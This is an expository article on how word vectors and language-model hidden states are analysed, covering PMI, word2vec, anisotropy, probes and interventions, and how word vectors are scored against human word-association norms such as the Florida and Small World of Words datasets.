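# Word Association Norms, Word Analogies and Hidden-State Dynamics as Ways of Explaining Word Representations

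## What word vectors and hidden states are, and what explaining them means

A word representation is a vector, a list of numbers that stands for a word inside a program that processes language. Older systems give each word one fixed vector. Recurrent networks and transformers (the design behind today's large language models) compute a new vector for a word each time it appears in a text. Training on large amounts of text determines all of these numbers, and nobody can tell what the 200th number in the vector for *doctor* stands for by looking at it.

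Researchers have tried several ways to find out what the numbers encode. They compare vectors with word association norms, which record the words people give in response to a cue word. They test analogies by checking whether the direction from *man* to *woman* matches the direction from *king* to *queen*. They also track a network's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally, as it processes a sentence word by word. Judging the results requires knowing where the vectors come from.

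### Word vectors from co-occurrence

The simplest word vectors are rows of counts. Take a large body of text (a corpus), go through it word by word, and at each word note the neighbours that fall inside a context window, say the two words before it and the two after. Suppose a very small corpus gave these invented counts:

| | egg | bird | hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ostrich | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| emu | 3 | 5 | 1 |
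| doctor | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a vector of three numbers. The usual measure of closeness between two rows is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For *ostrich* and *emu* it is 0.98, and for *ostrich* and *doctor* it is 0.09. The vectors for the two birds are close even if the words never appear near each other in the corpus, because they appear near the same words. *Semantic memory* (Kumar, 2020), a review of psychological models of word meaning, uses the same birds to distinguish two kinds of relatedness. *Ostrich* and *egg* may become related because they occur together, and *ostrich* and *emu* because they occur with similar words.

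Raw counts have an obvious fault, which is that words like *a* and *the* stand next to everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Church and Hanks brought the measure into computational work on language in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990). In 15 million words of Associated Press news, they counted *doctors* 1,105 times, *nurses* 241 times, and *doctors* followed by *nurses* within a five-word window 30 times. Chance would produce about 0.018 such pairs. The ratio is roughly 1,690, and its logarithm to base 2 is 10.7. The word *a* came before *doctors* more often, 41 times, but it occurs 284,690 times in the corpus, so the pair scores only 0.95. These scores are all too high by 2, because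 a five-word window has four positions where the second word can appear. After correction, *doctors* and *nurses* score 8.7, while *a* and *doctors* occur together less often than chance predicts.

Psychologists collect association norms by showing people a cue and recording the first word that comes to mind. The best-known collection at the time covered 200 words and took a few thousand participants. Church and Hanks called this method costly and unreliable and proposed estimating the norms from text instead. For *doctor*, people most often replied *nurse*, then *sick*, *health*, *medicine* and *hospital*. The corpus gave *dentists*, *nurses*, *treating*, *treat* and *hospitals*. The lists are clearly similar, but the corpus's top five lacks *sick* and *health*, and similar lists for one word are weak evidence that text can replace the experiment in general. Church and Hanks's score also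 differs from PMI, which is symmetric. They counted only cases where the first word comes before the second, so the score depends on word order. In a larger sample, *doctors* preceded *nurses* 99 times and followed it 10 times.

PMI is unreliable for rare pairs (Church and Hanks ignored any pair they had seen five times or fewer), and a pair that never occurs together has a PMI of minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. A common remedy is to replace every negative value with zero. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, offer some intuition for this by noting that people easily connect Canada with snow but find it much harder to think of things that Canada does not go with.

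The main result of their paper concerns word2vec, a program that learns vectors without ever building a count table. Its method, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives each word a vector *w* and each context word a second vector *c*. For every pair that occurs in the corpus, training raises the dot product *w · c*. It also draws *k* context words at random and lowers their dot products with *w*. For one observed pair the quantity to maximise is

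$$\log \sigma(w \cdot c) + k\,\mathbb{E}_{c_N}\left[\log \sigma(-w \cdot c_N)\right]$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Levy and Goldberg gathered all the terms that involve one particular pair. The pair occurs #(*w*,*c*) times as a real example, and training can expect it *k*·#(*w*)·#(*c*)/|*D*| times as a random one, where |*D*| is the total number of pairs. Setting the derivative to zero makes the exponential of *w · c* equal to the first number divided by the second. Taking logarithms gives

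$$w \cdot c = \mathrm{PMI}(w, c) - \log k$$

Multiplying the matrix of word vectors by the matrix of context vectors therefore gives the PMI table, shifted down by a constant. In this sense, word2vec implicitly factorises the table.

The equation is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently. In practice they have too few. On 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with *k* = 5, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 36% at 500 dimensions and by 7% at 1,000. When the vectors can't fit every pair, the method fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) builds on the equation and repeats the condition about dimension. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski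 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vectors keep the strongest patterns in a table very close to PMI and drop the weaker ones.

The equation relates a word vector to a *context* vector, but most users discard the context vectors and take cosines between word vectors. These cosines measure the kind of relatedness between *ostrich* and *emu*, while PMI measures the kind between *ostrich* and *egg*. When the equation is applied to word association, a result about one kind does not carry over to the other without further work.

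### Hidden states

A static table has a single entry for *bank*, which must serve both the bank that lends money and the bank of a river. Recurrent networks get around this by carrying a vector along the sentence. At each time step, meaning one position in the sequence, the network combines the vector of the current word, *x*, with its own previous hidden state, *h*:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), who built the visual tool *LSTMVis* to inspect such networks, call the change in these vectors over the sequence "hidden state dynamics". The ordered series of states is a trajectory. If the network predicts the next word, a further matrix turns each state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. A popular variant, the LSTM, has two vectors at each step, a hidden state and a cell state, and Strobelt and colleagues found the cell states easier to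 work with. Because the same *F* applies at every step, researchers can also study it as a dynamical system and look for fixed points, which are states that *F* leaves unchanged.

A transformer processes the text in layers, with no such *F* passing one state along. In each layer, the vector at each position takes in a weighted sum of information from other positions, an operation called attention. In GPT-type models, attention uses only the current and earlier positions. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) gives the example "October was cold", in which the vector at *October* belongs to the same word in every layer but its numbers change between layers. A transformer's hidden state is therefore identified by both a position and a layer, and a trajectory can follow hidden states across positions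 or across layers.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much context changes a word's hidden states in three models, the recurrent ELMo and the transformers BERT and GPT-2, using words that occur in at least five different contexts. In every layer, the best single static vector accounted on average for less than 5% of the variance in a word's states. The words *the*, *of* and *to* were among the most variable, which suggests that the variety of contexts a word appears in matters more than its number of meanings.

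The word "dynamics" can be confusing here because it can refer to changes during training or to changes in the hidden state as a model reads a sequence. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, compared a model with itself at different stages of training and found that it learned parts of speech before topics. They did not measure how the hidden state changes between the first and last word of a sentence. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, studied both kinds of change. Over training, the lower layers of recurrent networks settled before the upper ones. Over a sequence, the hidden state varied a great deal, even after allowing for linear transformations. Their paper uses "timestep" for both moments in training and positions in a sequence, so readers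 have to check which one a given graph shows.

### Why cosines between hidden states mislead

In most models the hidden states lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. This is called anisotropy, and it makes any two hidden states look similar. Ethayarajh found that two random words in GPT-2 had a cosine of about 0.6 in the middle layers and nearly 1 in the last. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports averages for newer models, from 0.86 for a small BLOOM model to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested Mamba, a model that carries a state along the text as recurrent networks do, on ten sentences about subjects such as cats, pizza and quantum mechanics. The final states had a mean cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's outputs over each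 sentence gave 0.45, so the model did represent differences between the sentences that the cosine of the final states failed to show.

A large vector shared by all hidden states can make the cosines for unrelated and closely related words almost equal. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. If two words are unrelated and their individual parts have a cosine of 0, their hidden states have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.990. If the words are closely related and their individual parts have a cosine of 0.8, their hidden states have a cosine of 0.998, which is only 0.008 higher. Subtracting the shared vector changes the two cosines to 0 and 0.8.

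Holmström and colleagues cite work that attributes much of the anisotropy to such a shared shift. They also cite rival explanations based on how attention works and on Adam, the standard training algorithm. A few dimensions with unusually large values also contribute. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B peaked at 30 to 40.

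The standard remedy is centring, which subtracts a layer's mean hidden state from each state before taking cosines. Adler and colleagues do this for every measure they report. Ethayarajh instead subtracts the average cosine of random word pairs. In his example, if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a mean cosine of 0.95 between a word's states in different contexts means that context has changed the word a lot, even though the states look almost identical. Centring does not correct for a dimension whose values vary enormously around their mean. For that case, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) points to standardising, which puts all dimensions on the same scale.

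### Comparing, reading and intervening

Two vector spaces rarely share axes, or even the same number of dimensions, so one cannot compare their vectors number by number. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares the similarities between words within each space. For 100 words, it computes the similarity of all 4,950 pairs in each space and correlates the two lists. One of the lists can come from human data, such as how alike people judge the words to be. The result depends on the similarity measure used. A related measure, CKA, also checks whether items that are close in one space are close in the other. When Holmström and colleagues applied CKA across languages in 21 models, all the scores fell between 0.58 and 0.73 and were unrelated to how well a model transferred skills from English to other languages. A measure based only on each token's five nearest neighbours tracked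 that ability closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a hidden state, such as whether the word is a noun. Ethayarajh's premise is that if a simple linear model can predict the property accurately, the representation must already encode it. The probe has to be tested on words it was not trained on. Karkada and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the year from the vectors of words for historical years. When the number of dimensions available to the probe reached the number of training words, its error on those words fell to zero and its error on new words peaked.

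In an intervention, researchers change a representation and observe the output. They can delete a component, overwrite it with an average, or replace it with its value from another sentence. Adler and colleagues replaced what each attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) computes for a particular context with its average over a corpus. Early in training, this left the prediction error of three Pythia models unchanged. Later it raised the error, and by more as training continued. One can conclude that the models' predictions came to depend on context-specific attention only later in training, which no probe could have shown. However, an altered state may be unlike any the network produces by itself, and the output may then change for reasons that have little to do with the property under study.

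### Match, readability and use

When someone says that a vector "represents" a property, they may be making any of three claims, and each commits them to more about the model than the last:

1. Match: the representation agrees with human behaviour.
2. Readability: a probe can recover the property from the representation.
3. Use: the model's output depends on the property.

RSA and comparisons with association norms test for a match. A match can arise without a shared mechanism, since text statistics may shape both the vectors and people's responses. Kumar makes a related point about psychology, that a theory of how memory stores meaning still needs a theory of how people produce an answer. Probes test whether information can be read from a representation, but showing that the model uses that information requires an intervention.

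A linear probe can read a property from a network's hidden state even if the property has no effect on the output. For example, a network could read a string of words and brackets and output, after each step, whether a closing bracket may come next. Its hidden state has two numbers. The first goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket, and the network outputs "yes" whenever this number is above zero. The second goes up by one at every step. A linear probe can read the position in the sequence from this state without error, because the second number is the position. But setting that number to zero at every step would not change the output on any input, because neither the output rule nor the update of the first number uses it.

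In a trained network the weights are rarely exactly zero, and a property may matter for one task and not for another. But such a network still receives information that it may never use. Karkada and colleagues could read years from static word vectors, so the year is already readable in the input of a network that takes vectors of this kind, whether or not the network's predictions depend on it. There is evidence that predictions do depend on such information for days of the week and months. Adler and colleagues credit Engels and co-workers with finding that language models arrange these words in circles, and with causal evidence that the models use the circles.

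## Comparing word vectors with human association norms

Church and Hanks wanted to estimate association norms from text because collecting them from people was expensive. Psychologists have since collected much larger sets of norms, which researchers now mostly use as a standard for testing vectors derived from text.

### Collecting the norms

Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber published the University of South Florida norms in 2004. More than 6,000 people gave one response to each cue they saw. The norms cover about 5,000 cues, each answered by at least 100 people, and contain about 72,000 cue-response pairs. *Modeling Abnormal Priming in Alzheimer's Patients with a Free Association Network* reports that 76% of the cues are nouns and 16% are homographs, words with one spelling and several meanings.

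The association strength of a pair is the share of participants who gave that response to that cue. These rows come from Vulić, Kiela and Korhonen (2017), in *Evaluation by Association*, the most thorough comparison of the Florida norms with word vectors from that period:

| Cue → response | Share who gave it | Forward strength | Backward strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lunch* → *dinner* | 42 of 156 people | 0.269 | 0.096 |
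| *lunch* → *food* | 32 of 156 people | 0.205 | 0.011 |
| *lunch* → *eat* | 13 of 156 people | 0.083 | 0 |
| *lunch* → *box* | 9 of 156 people | 0.058 | 0 |
| *lunch* → *noon* | 6 of 156 people | 0.038 | 0.200 |
| *noon* → *lunch* | 30 of 150 people | 0.200 | 0.038 |
| *food* → *eat* | 73 of 180 people | 0.406 | 0.409 |

Forward strength is the proportion of people who answer a cue with a given response, and backward strength is the proportion who give the original cue when shown that response. One person in five answers *noon* with *lunch*, but only one in 26 answers *lunch* with *noon*. A cosine is the same in both directions, which is an objection to using it for this comparison at all. The gap is not always large, since people answer *food* with *eat* about as often as *eat* with *food*.

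Association strengths are easier to interpret than similarity ratings. A strength of 0.2 means that one person in five gave that response, but nobody can say exactly what a similarity of 7.69 on a ten-point scale means. Strengths are still estimates from a sample. A word that 1% of the population would give has about a 20% chance of never turning up among 156 people, so a strength of zero doesn't show that there is no association.

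Most people answer *umbrella* with *rain*, so if each person gives only one response, the weaker associates never get recorded. De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro (2016), in *Predicting human similarity judgments with distributional models*, use this example to explain why Small World of Words, an online project, asks volunteers for three different responses to each cue. Participants are instructed to respond only to the cue, not to their own previous answer. According to Small World of Words' *Research resources*, the English data contain 100 first, 100 second and 100 third responses to each of 12,292 cues.

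*The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) reports 868,814 responses to 5,877 cues, from 55 people per cue. Of the 85,227 different responses, more than half occur only once. A spell checker and a search of Wikipedia titles recognised 97% of the responses. The rest went to a language model for correction, and its output matched human corrections in 66% of test cases. The release includes the raw responses, so users can undo these corrections.

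### Scoring vectors against the norms

For each cue, such as *lunch*, a program computes the cosine between the cue's vector and the vector of every other word in a fixed vocabulary, then sorts the words from highest to lowest cosine. It compares this ranking with the responses people gave to the cue and averages the result over all cues. Different ways of comparing the ranking with the responses penalise different errors.

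Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of the words people gave matches the human ordering. It ignores all other words, however high the model ranks them. The remaining measures come from research on search engines and treat the cue as a query. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant response, so it is 1/3 if that response comes third. Average precision is calculated by finding the share of words that are relevant from the top of the list down to each relevant response, then averaging these shares. For both measures, Vulić and colleagues count a response as relevant if at least three people gave it. The averages over all cues are called MRR and MAP.

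Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, also takes account of association strength. Each word in the model's ranking contributes a gain that depends on its strength *s*, and the gain shrinks the further down the word appears:

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2^{s_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ranking gives NDCG. Suppose that *lunch* had only three responses, *dinner* (0.269), *food* (0.205) and *eat* (0.083). Their gains are 0.205, 0.153 and 0.059, and the divisors for the first three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2. The ideal order gives

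$$0.205 + \frac{0.153}{1.585} + \frac{0.059}{2} = 0.331$$

A model that swaps *dinner* and *food* gets

$$0.153 + \frac{0.205}{1.585} + \frac{0.059}{2} = 0.312$$

and its NDCG is 0.312/0.331, or 0.94. Now take a second model that has the three words in the right order but puts an unrelated word, say *gravel*, ahead of them all. The four measures disagree about which model is worse:

| Measure | *Dinner* and *food* swapped | *Gravel* in first place |
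|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| NDCG | 0.94 | 0.70 |

A model can get a perfect rank correlation even if it ranks *gravel* as the closest word to *lunch*. Reciprocal rank and average precision don't change when two true associates of *lunch* swap places. NDCG falls in both cases, and it falls further when the error is an unrelated word like *gravel*.

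Scores also depend on the size of the vocabulary. When Vulić and colleagues drew candidate responses from the 100,000 most frequent words, the best model had an NDCG of 0.280. When they used only the 10,070 words in the Florida norms, the same vectors scored 0.380. The order of the models hardly changed, so the smaller vocabulary is good enough for ranking them, but scores from studies with different vocabularies aren't comparable.

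### What the 2017 comparison found

Vulić and colleagues tested 14 models on 4,992 cues. All of them predate today's language models, and the scores are of historical interest as a measure of what vectors can do. Most of the models are static word vectors. GloVe learns from a table of co-occurrence counts, and word2vec appears with several kinds of context. The paraphrase-tuned vectors received extra training on pairs of phrases that mean the same. The topic model is an older approach from psychology, which treats a response as a word drawn from one of the topics that the cue suggests. A selection of the results, all with the smaller vocabulary:

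| Model | Rank correlation | MRR | MAP | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic model | 0.230 | 0.153 | 0.048 | 0.128 |
| PMI counts, reduced to 500 dimensions | 0.255 | 0.294 | 0.094 | 0.226 |
| GloVe, 50 dimensions | 0.280 | 0.318 | 0.105 | 0.249 |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | 0.337 | 0.473 | 0.183 | 0.380 |
| word2vec, window 2, 2 billion words | 0.263 | 0.315 | 0.098 | 0.226 |
| word2vec, window 5, 2 billion words | 0.283 | 0.372 | 0.122 | 0.278 |
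| word2vec, grammatical contexts, 2 billion words | 0.240 | 0.281 | 0.081 | 0.187 |
| word2vec, window 2, 8 billion words | 0.322 | 0.452 | 0.169 | 0.358 |
| Paraphrase-tuned | 0.302 | 0.388 | 0.138 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase-tuned with linguistic constraints | 0.265 | 0.372 | 0.130 | 0.284 |

(The paper prints two different pairs of MAP and NDCG values for the last model. The lower pair is identical to its result with the 100,000-word vocabulary and looks like a copying error, so the table has the higher pair.)

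The best model, GloVe with 300 dimensions, has an MRR of 0.473. A model that always ranked its first relevant response second would score 0.5, so the vectors often find something that people also say. They are much worse at finding all the responses (MAP of 0.183) and at putting them in order (rank correlation of 0.337). The paper gives no measure of human agreement, such as how well one half of the participants predicts the other half, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the vectors.

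The rows for word2vec suggest that the definition of context matters. The third of the three models trained on 2 billion words uses grammatical contexts, where a word's neighbours are the words it depends on or that depend on it in the sentence. It does worst of the three on association but best on SimLex-999, a list of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity in a strict sense. Vulić and colleagues then trained the same word2vec model with windows from 1 to 30 words. As the window grew, association scores rose and SimLex-999 scores fell.

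Word vectors trained with a narrow context window reflect which words can fill the same slot in a sentence. *Lunch* and *dinner* both follow *ate* and *for*, so their vectors end up close. A wide window also includes words from the rest of the passage, such as *restaurant* and *menu*. These words also appear around *waiter*, so its vector moves towards that of *lunch*, although *waiter* could hardly replace *lunch* in any sentence. People who hear *lunch* may well think of a waiter, but they would not call the two similar.

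Vulić and colleagues also ranked the models by their scores on each test and correlated the rankings. The rankings from the different association measures correlated with one another at 0.92 or above. Their correlations with the SimLex-999 ranking ran from −0.20 to 0.10. For example, the paraphrase-tuned vectors with linguistic constraints score 0.74 on SimLex-999, against 0.46 for word2vec trained on 8 billion words, but they score lower than that word2vec model on association. The association rankings correlated at 0.66 to 0.74 with the ranking on MEN, a test in which people rated how related two words are.

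Vulić and colleagues conclude that association and similarity are very distinct relations, which is a slightly stronger claim than these numbers support. With at most 14 models, any correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 is compatible with both zero and a moderate relationship. Some of the models had also been trained specifically for similarity, which makes the two rankings differ more. The correlation is calculated across models, so it doesn't show that associated words tend to be dissimilar. *Bio-SimVerb and Bio-SimLex* points out that the Florida norms contain many similar pairs, such as *wash* and *rinse*, as well as related but dissimilar ones, such as *player* and *team*. Scores on MEN fell with wider windows, although one would expect a test of relatedness to behave like a test of association, and Vulić and colleagues wonder whether MEN measures relatedness properly.

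The window experiment doesn't depend on any of this, and its result is more informative. Changing one setting, while keeping the same training method and text, produced vectors that were better on one test and worse on the other. Words whose vectors have a high cosine are "similar" in a sense that the model's designer chose, often unintentionally. In Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018), *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*, the nearest neighbours of *color* in a model with grammatical contexts include *colors*, *coloration* and *hue*. In fastText, a relative of word2vec that also learns from fragments of words, they include *barcolor* and several strings in which *color* is attached to a symbol. A comparison restricted to the words in the norms would leave out such strings.

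### Predicting similarity from associations

De Deyne and colleagues asked whether text or association norms better predict people's judgements of word pairs. For text, they assembled 2.16 billion words from film subtitles, fiction, newspapers, websites and a simplified Wikipedia. For the norms, they used an early version of the English Small World of Words, with about 10,000 cues and an average of 267 responses per cue. From each source they built a simple model, which weights the counts by PMI and sets negative values to zero, and a more elaborate model, which for text was word2vec.

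For associations it was a random walk. One can picture the norms as a network in which each cue has links to its responses, and a walker moves from word to word, choosing each link with a probability equal to its strength. If **P** is the table of these probabilities, the chance of getting from one word to another in exactly *r* steps is an entry of **P***ʳ*. The model adds up the paths of all lengths and multiplies a path of *r* steps by α*ʳ*, with α = 0.75, so that long paths count for less:

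$$G = \sum_{r=0}^{\infty} (\alpha P)^r = (I - \alpha P)^{-1}$$

After a further PMI weighting, each row of *G* is a word's vector. In the norms, people gave 92 different responses to *tiger*. The random walk links *tiger* to about 559 more words, including *zebra*, *cheetah* and *claws*, which nobody had given as a response.

De Deyne and colleagues then correlated the cosines from each model with human judgements in eight data sets. Five of the eight, and the average over all of them:

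| Judgements | Text, counts | Text, word2vec | Associations, counts | Associations, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, relatedness | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| MEN, relatedness | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Radinsky 2011, relatedness | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| SimLex-999, similarity | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Remote triads | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

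In the remote triads task, people choose the most related pair out of three words that have little to do with each other, such as *cloud*, *tennis* and *surgeon*. The advantage of associations is largest on SimLex-999. This is compatible with Vulić and colleagues' finding that doing well on association has little to do with doing well on similarity, because the two papers use the norms differently. Vulić and colleagues use the strength of the link between two words, such as *lunch* and *noon*. De Deyne and colleagues compare the full sets of responses to two words, so *lunch* and *dinner* are close if people respond to both with *food* and *eat*. One can also compute both kinds of relatedness from text, where *ostrich* and *egg* occur together, while *ostrich* and *emu* occur with the same words.

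More text made little difference. GloVe vectors from 840 billion words reached an average of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for 64 billion. The number of responses mattered more. When De Deyne and colleagues used only each person's first response, the average for the simple association model fell from 0.78 to 0.67, no better than counts from text. The random walk's average fell only to 0.78, because indirect paths partly make up for the missing links. So part of the advantage comes from asking for three responses and from how the model uses them.

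To explain the rest, De Deyne and colleagues argue that people speak to inform each other. *Yellow* is a very strong associate of *banana*, but *yellow banana* is rare in text because most bananas are yellow and saying so adds nothing. If that is right, counts from text will underestimate the properties that everyone takes for granted. They also acknowledge a less interesting explanation for some of the result. Associations and similarity judgements both come from people, so a model that learns from one has an advantage in predicting the other. The correlations also don't show whether text vectors lack the missing information or whether cosine similarity gives it too little weight, so probes are needed to find out.

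### What associations add to text

In *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) trained such probes. They collected 292 sets of word ratings and other measurements, called psychNorms. These include how pleasant a word is (valence), how exciting it is (arousal), how much control people have over what it refers to (dominance), how concrete it is and the age at which children learn it. They compared 10 sets of vectors from text, 10 from behaviour (including several from free associations) and 6 from brain and eye-movement recordings.

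Representational similarity analysis gave an average correlation of 0.41 between two text spaces and 0.20 between a text space and a behavioural one. Hussain and colleagues take this as evidence that behaviour encodes different information. However, the behavioural spaces have an average correlation of only 0.22 with each other. They include free associations, ratings of smell and touch, and judgements about pictures, so their low average correlation with text is weak evidence about associations in particular.

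Hussain and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict each rating from each set of vectors, and scored it by R², the share of the variation in the ratings of new words that it predicts. Text vectors scored higher overall, with a median of 0.38 against 0.22 for behavioural vectors. The best text vectors led the best behavioural ones by 0.27 on both age of acquisition and part of speech. The best behavioural vectors led by 0.15 on dominance, 0.08 on arousal and 0.07 on valence, although they came from far less data.

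Hussain and colleagues also tested what associations add to text vectors. They joined the best text vectors to the best association vectors, which came from Small World of Words, and trained the probes on the combination. Since any additional numbers may help a probe, they compared this with joining two different sets of text vectors, using the same words throughout. Adding associations helped more than adding a second set of text vectors for dominance (by 0.08), arousal (0.07) and valence (0.05), and by smaller amounts for goals, bodily action, and moral and social ratings. Adding more text helped more for word frequency, familiarity and the speed at which people recognise a word. The differences are modest, and both sets of text vectors were static: CBOW (a variant of word2vec) trained on Google News, and fastText. The results therefore don't show that a present-day language model lacks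 this information.

In the German study, Aeschbach and colleagues compared association vectors with fastText and with BGE-M3, a newer transformer model that produces embeddings for text in many languages. On six sets of relatedness judgements, the best association vectors had an average correlation of 0.73 with people's answers, compared with 0.52 for BGE-M3 and 0.49 for fastText. The transformer was therefore only slightly closer to the association vectors than the static model was, but it received each word without context, so this was not an ideal test of it. FastText predicted ratings better than associations did, with an average R² of 0.67 compared with 0.60, mainly because it was better on concreteness and age of acquisition. Combining the two raised the average to 0.72. Aeschbach and colleagues suggest that associations contain information that the text model doesn't encode, but they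 did not include a comparison with a second set of text vectors, as Hussain and colleagues did, and the combination had twice as many dimensions as either part.

### What the norms mix together

All of these comparisons use the norms as a record of what words mean to people, but meaning is only one of the reasons people say *noon* after *lunch*. Even when responses do reflect meaning, association strength doesn't show whether the words are related by cause (*fire* and *smoke*), use (*broom* and *floor*) or category (*bus* and *train*).

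Some words are common responses to almost anything. In the German norms the most frequent response is *money*, which is among the top two in five of the six languages that Aeschbach and colleagues compare. How often a word appears as a response across all cues predicts how quickly people recognise it as a word. From the second school year on, these correlations lie between about 0.5 and 0.6, higher than for the word's frequency in film subtitles. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) lists frequency and concreteness among the known influences on association. A model can therefore score points without using the cue. One that always answered *money, water, food* would give a correct response to *lunch* and quite a few other cues. Vulić and colleagues report no such baseline, so one can't tell how much of a score of 0.380 comes from predicting words that are common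 responses overall.

Set phrases are another source of responses. Nine people answered *lunch* with *box*, probably to complete *lunch box*, and nobody answered *box* with *lunch*. Cosine is the wrong measure for this link because the two words have little in common beyond the phrase, but PMI would detect it. Researchers who study set phrases have to separate the effect of the phrase from the association between its words by hand. *Cross-Language Influences in the Processing of Multiword Expressions* compares *sun and moon* with *star and moon*. *Sun* and *star* lead to *moon* about equally often in the Florida norms (0.15 and 0.115), so any remaining advantage for *sun and moon* should come from the familiar phrase.

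People can also associate words by sound. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) includes the rhyming pair *quote* and *vote* in its classification of associations. Word2vec treats each word as an indivisible symbol and has no information about its sound. FastText uses fragments of spelling, which would help with *quote* and *vote* but not with rhymes that have different spellings.

The responses also depend on who answers. *Music* is the second most frequent response in German and lower or absent in the top tens of the other languages, while the Mandarin top ten includes *cute* and *game*. Of the German participants, 71% were women, and of those who stated their education, 65% had a degree, about twice the share among German adults. Responses also vary with age. *Comparing child word associations to adult associative norms* found 25 pairs that at least two children had produced, eight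 of which had no strength in the adult norms, in some cases because the adults were not given the cue. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) also lists personal experience, emotion and cognitive style as influences. Norms average over these differences, so a vector that fits the norms may not fit any particular person's associations.

Finally, people have to retrieve a response from memory, and some are better at this than others. *Measuring semantic memory using associative and dissociative retrieval tasks* reports a correlation of −0.70 between verbal fluency (the ability to produce many words quickly) and the time a person needs for a free association. Retrieval also affects which words appear in the norms. The German data contain 318,104 first responses but only 258,796 third ones. Earlier responses can influence later ones, even though participants are told to think only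 of the cue.

Cosines and norms may disagree because a model of retrieval is missing, even if the vectors are fine. *Free Association in a Neural Network* (Richie, Aka and Bhatia, 2022) tested this idea by adding text vectors to an established model of how people recall lists of words. Given *stork*, for example, a person might say *baby*, *egg* and *mother*. In the model, each word changes a "context" vector, which keeps a trace of the cue and earlier responses and determines which word comes next. The text vectors determine how words change the context, and training on association norms sets how the context selects words. With some settings the model reduces to a plain comparison of text vectors, and with others to a random walk on a network. The full model predicted unseen associations better than either. Some of that improvement may come from content rather than retrieval, because the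 trained weights can pick up facts that the text vectors lack, such as the colour of bananas.

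## Whether a symmetric distance can represent association

Retrieval may also explain the most obvious mismatch between cosines and norms, which is that associations have a direction. People answer *stork* with *baby* far more often than they answer *baby* with *stork*, but the two vectors have only one cosine. Psychologists have long used facts of this kind against models that represent words as points in a space. The objection has four steps:

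1. In a spatial model, the association between two words depends only on the distance between their points.
2. Distances are symmetric. They also obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from *x* to *z* is never more than the distance from *x* to *y* plus the distance from *y* to *z*.
3. Associations are often asymmetric, and two strong ones can link words that have nothing to do with each other. People associate *asteroid* with *belt* and *belt* with *buckle*, but hardly anyone associates *asteroid* with *buckle*.
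4. Association therefore can't depend on distance alone.

Most of the dispute is about the first step.

### From similarity to association

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky objected to spatial models of similarity because similarity judgments aren't always symmetric. People tend to find North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Tversky's explanation was that people know more about China, so the features the two countries share make up a larger part of what people know about North Korea. Tversky and Gati later challenged the triangle inequality with examples like one from William James, in which a gas jet resembles the moon because both give light, and the moon resembles a ball because both are round, but a gas jet doesn't resemble a ball.

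In 1986 Tversky and Hutchinson added that geometry limits how many points can share a nearest neighbour. On a line, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others, and on a plane of at most five. *Fruit*, however, should be very close to *apple*, *orange*, *banana* and many other words. The limit rises with the number of dimensions, so it is a weaker objection to vectors with hundreds of dimensions.

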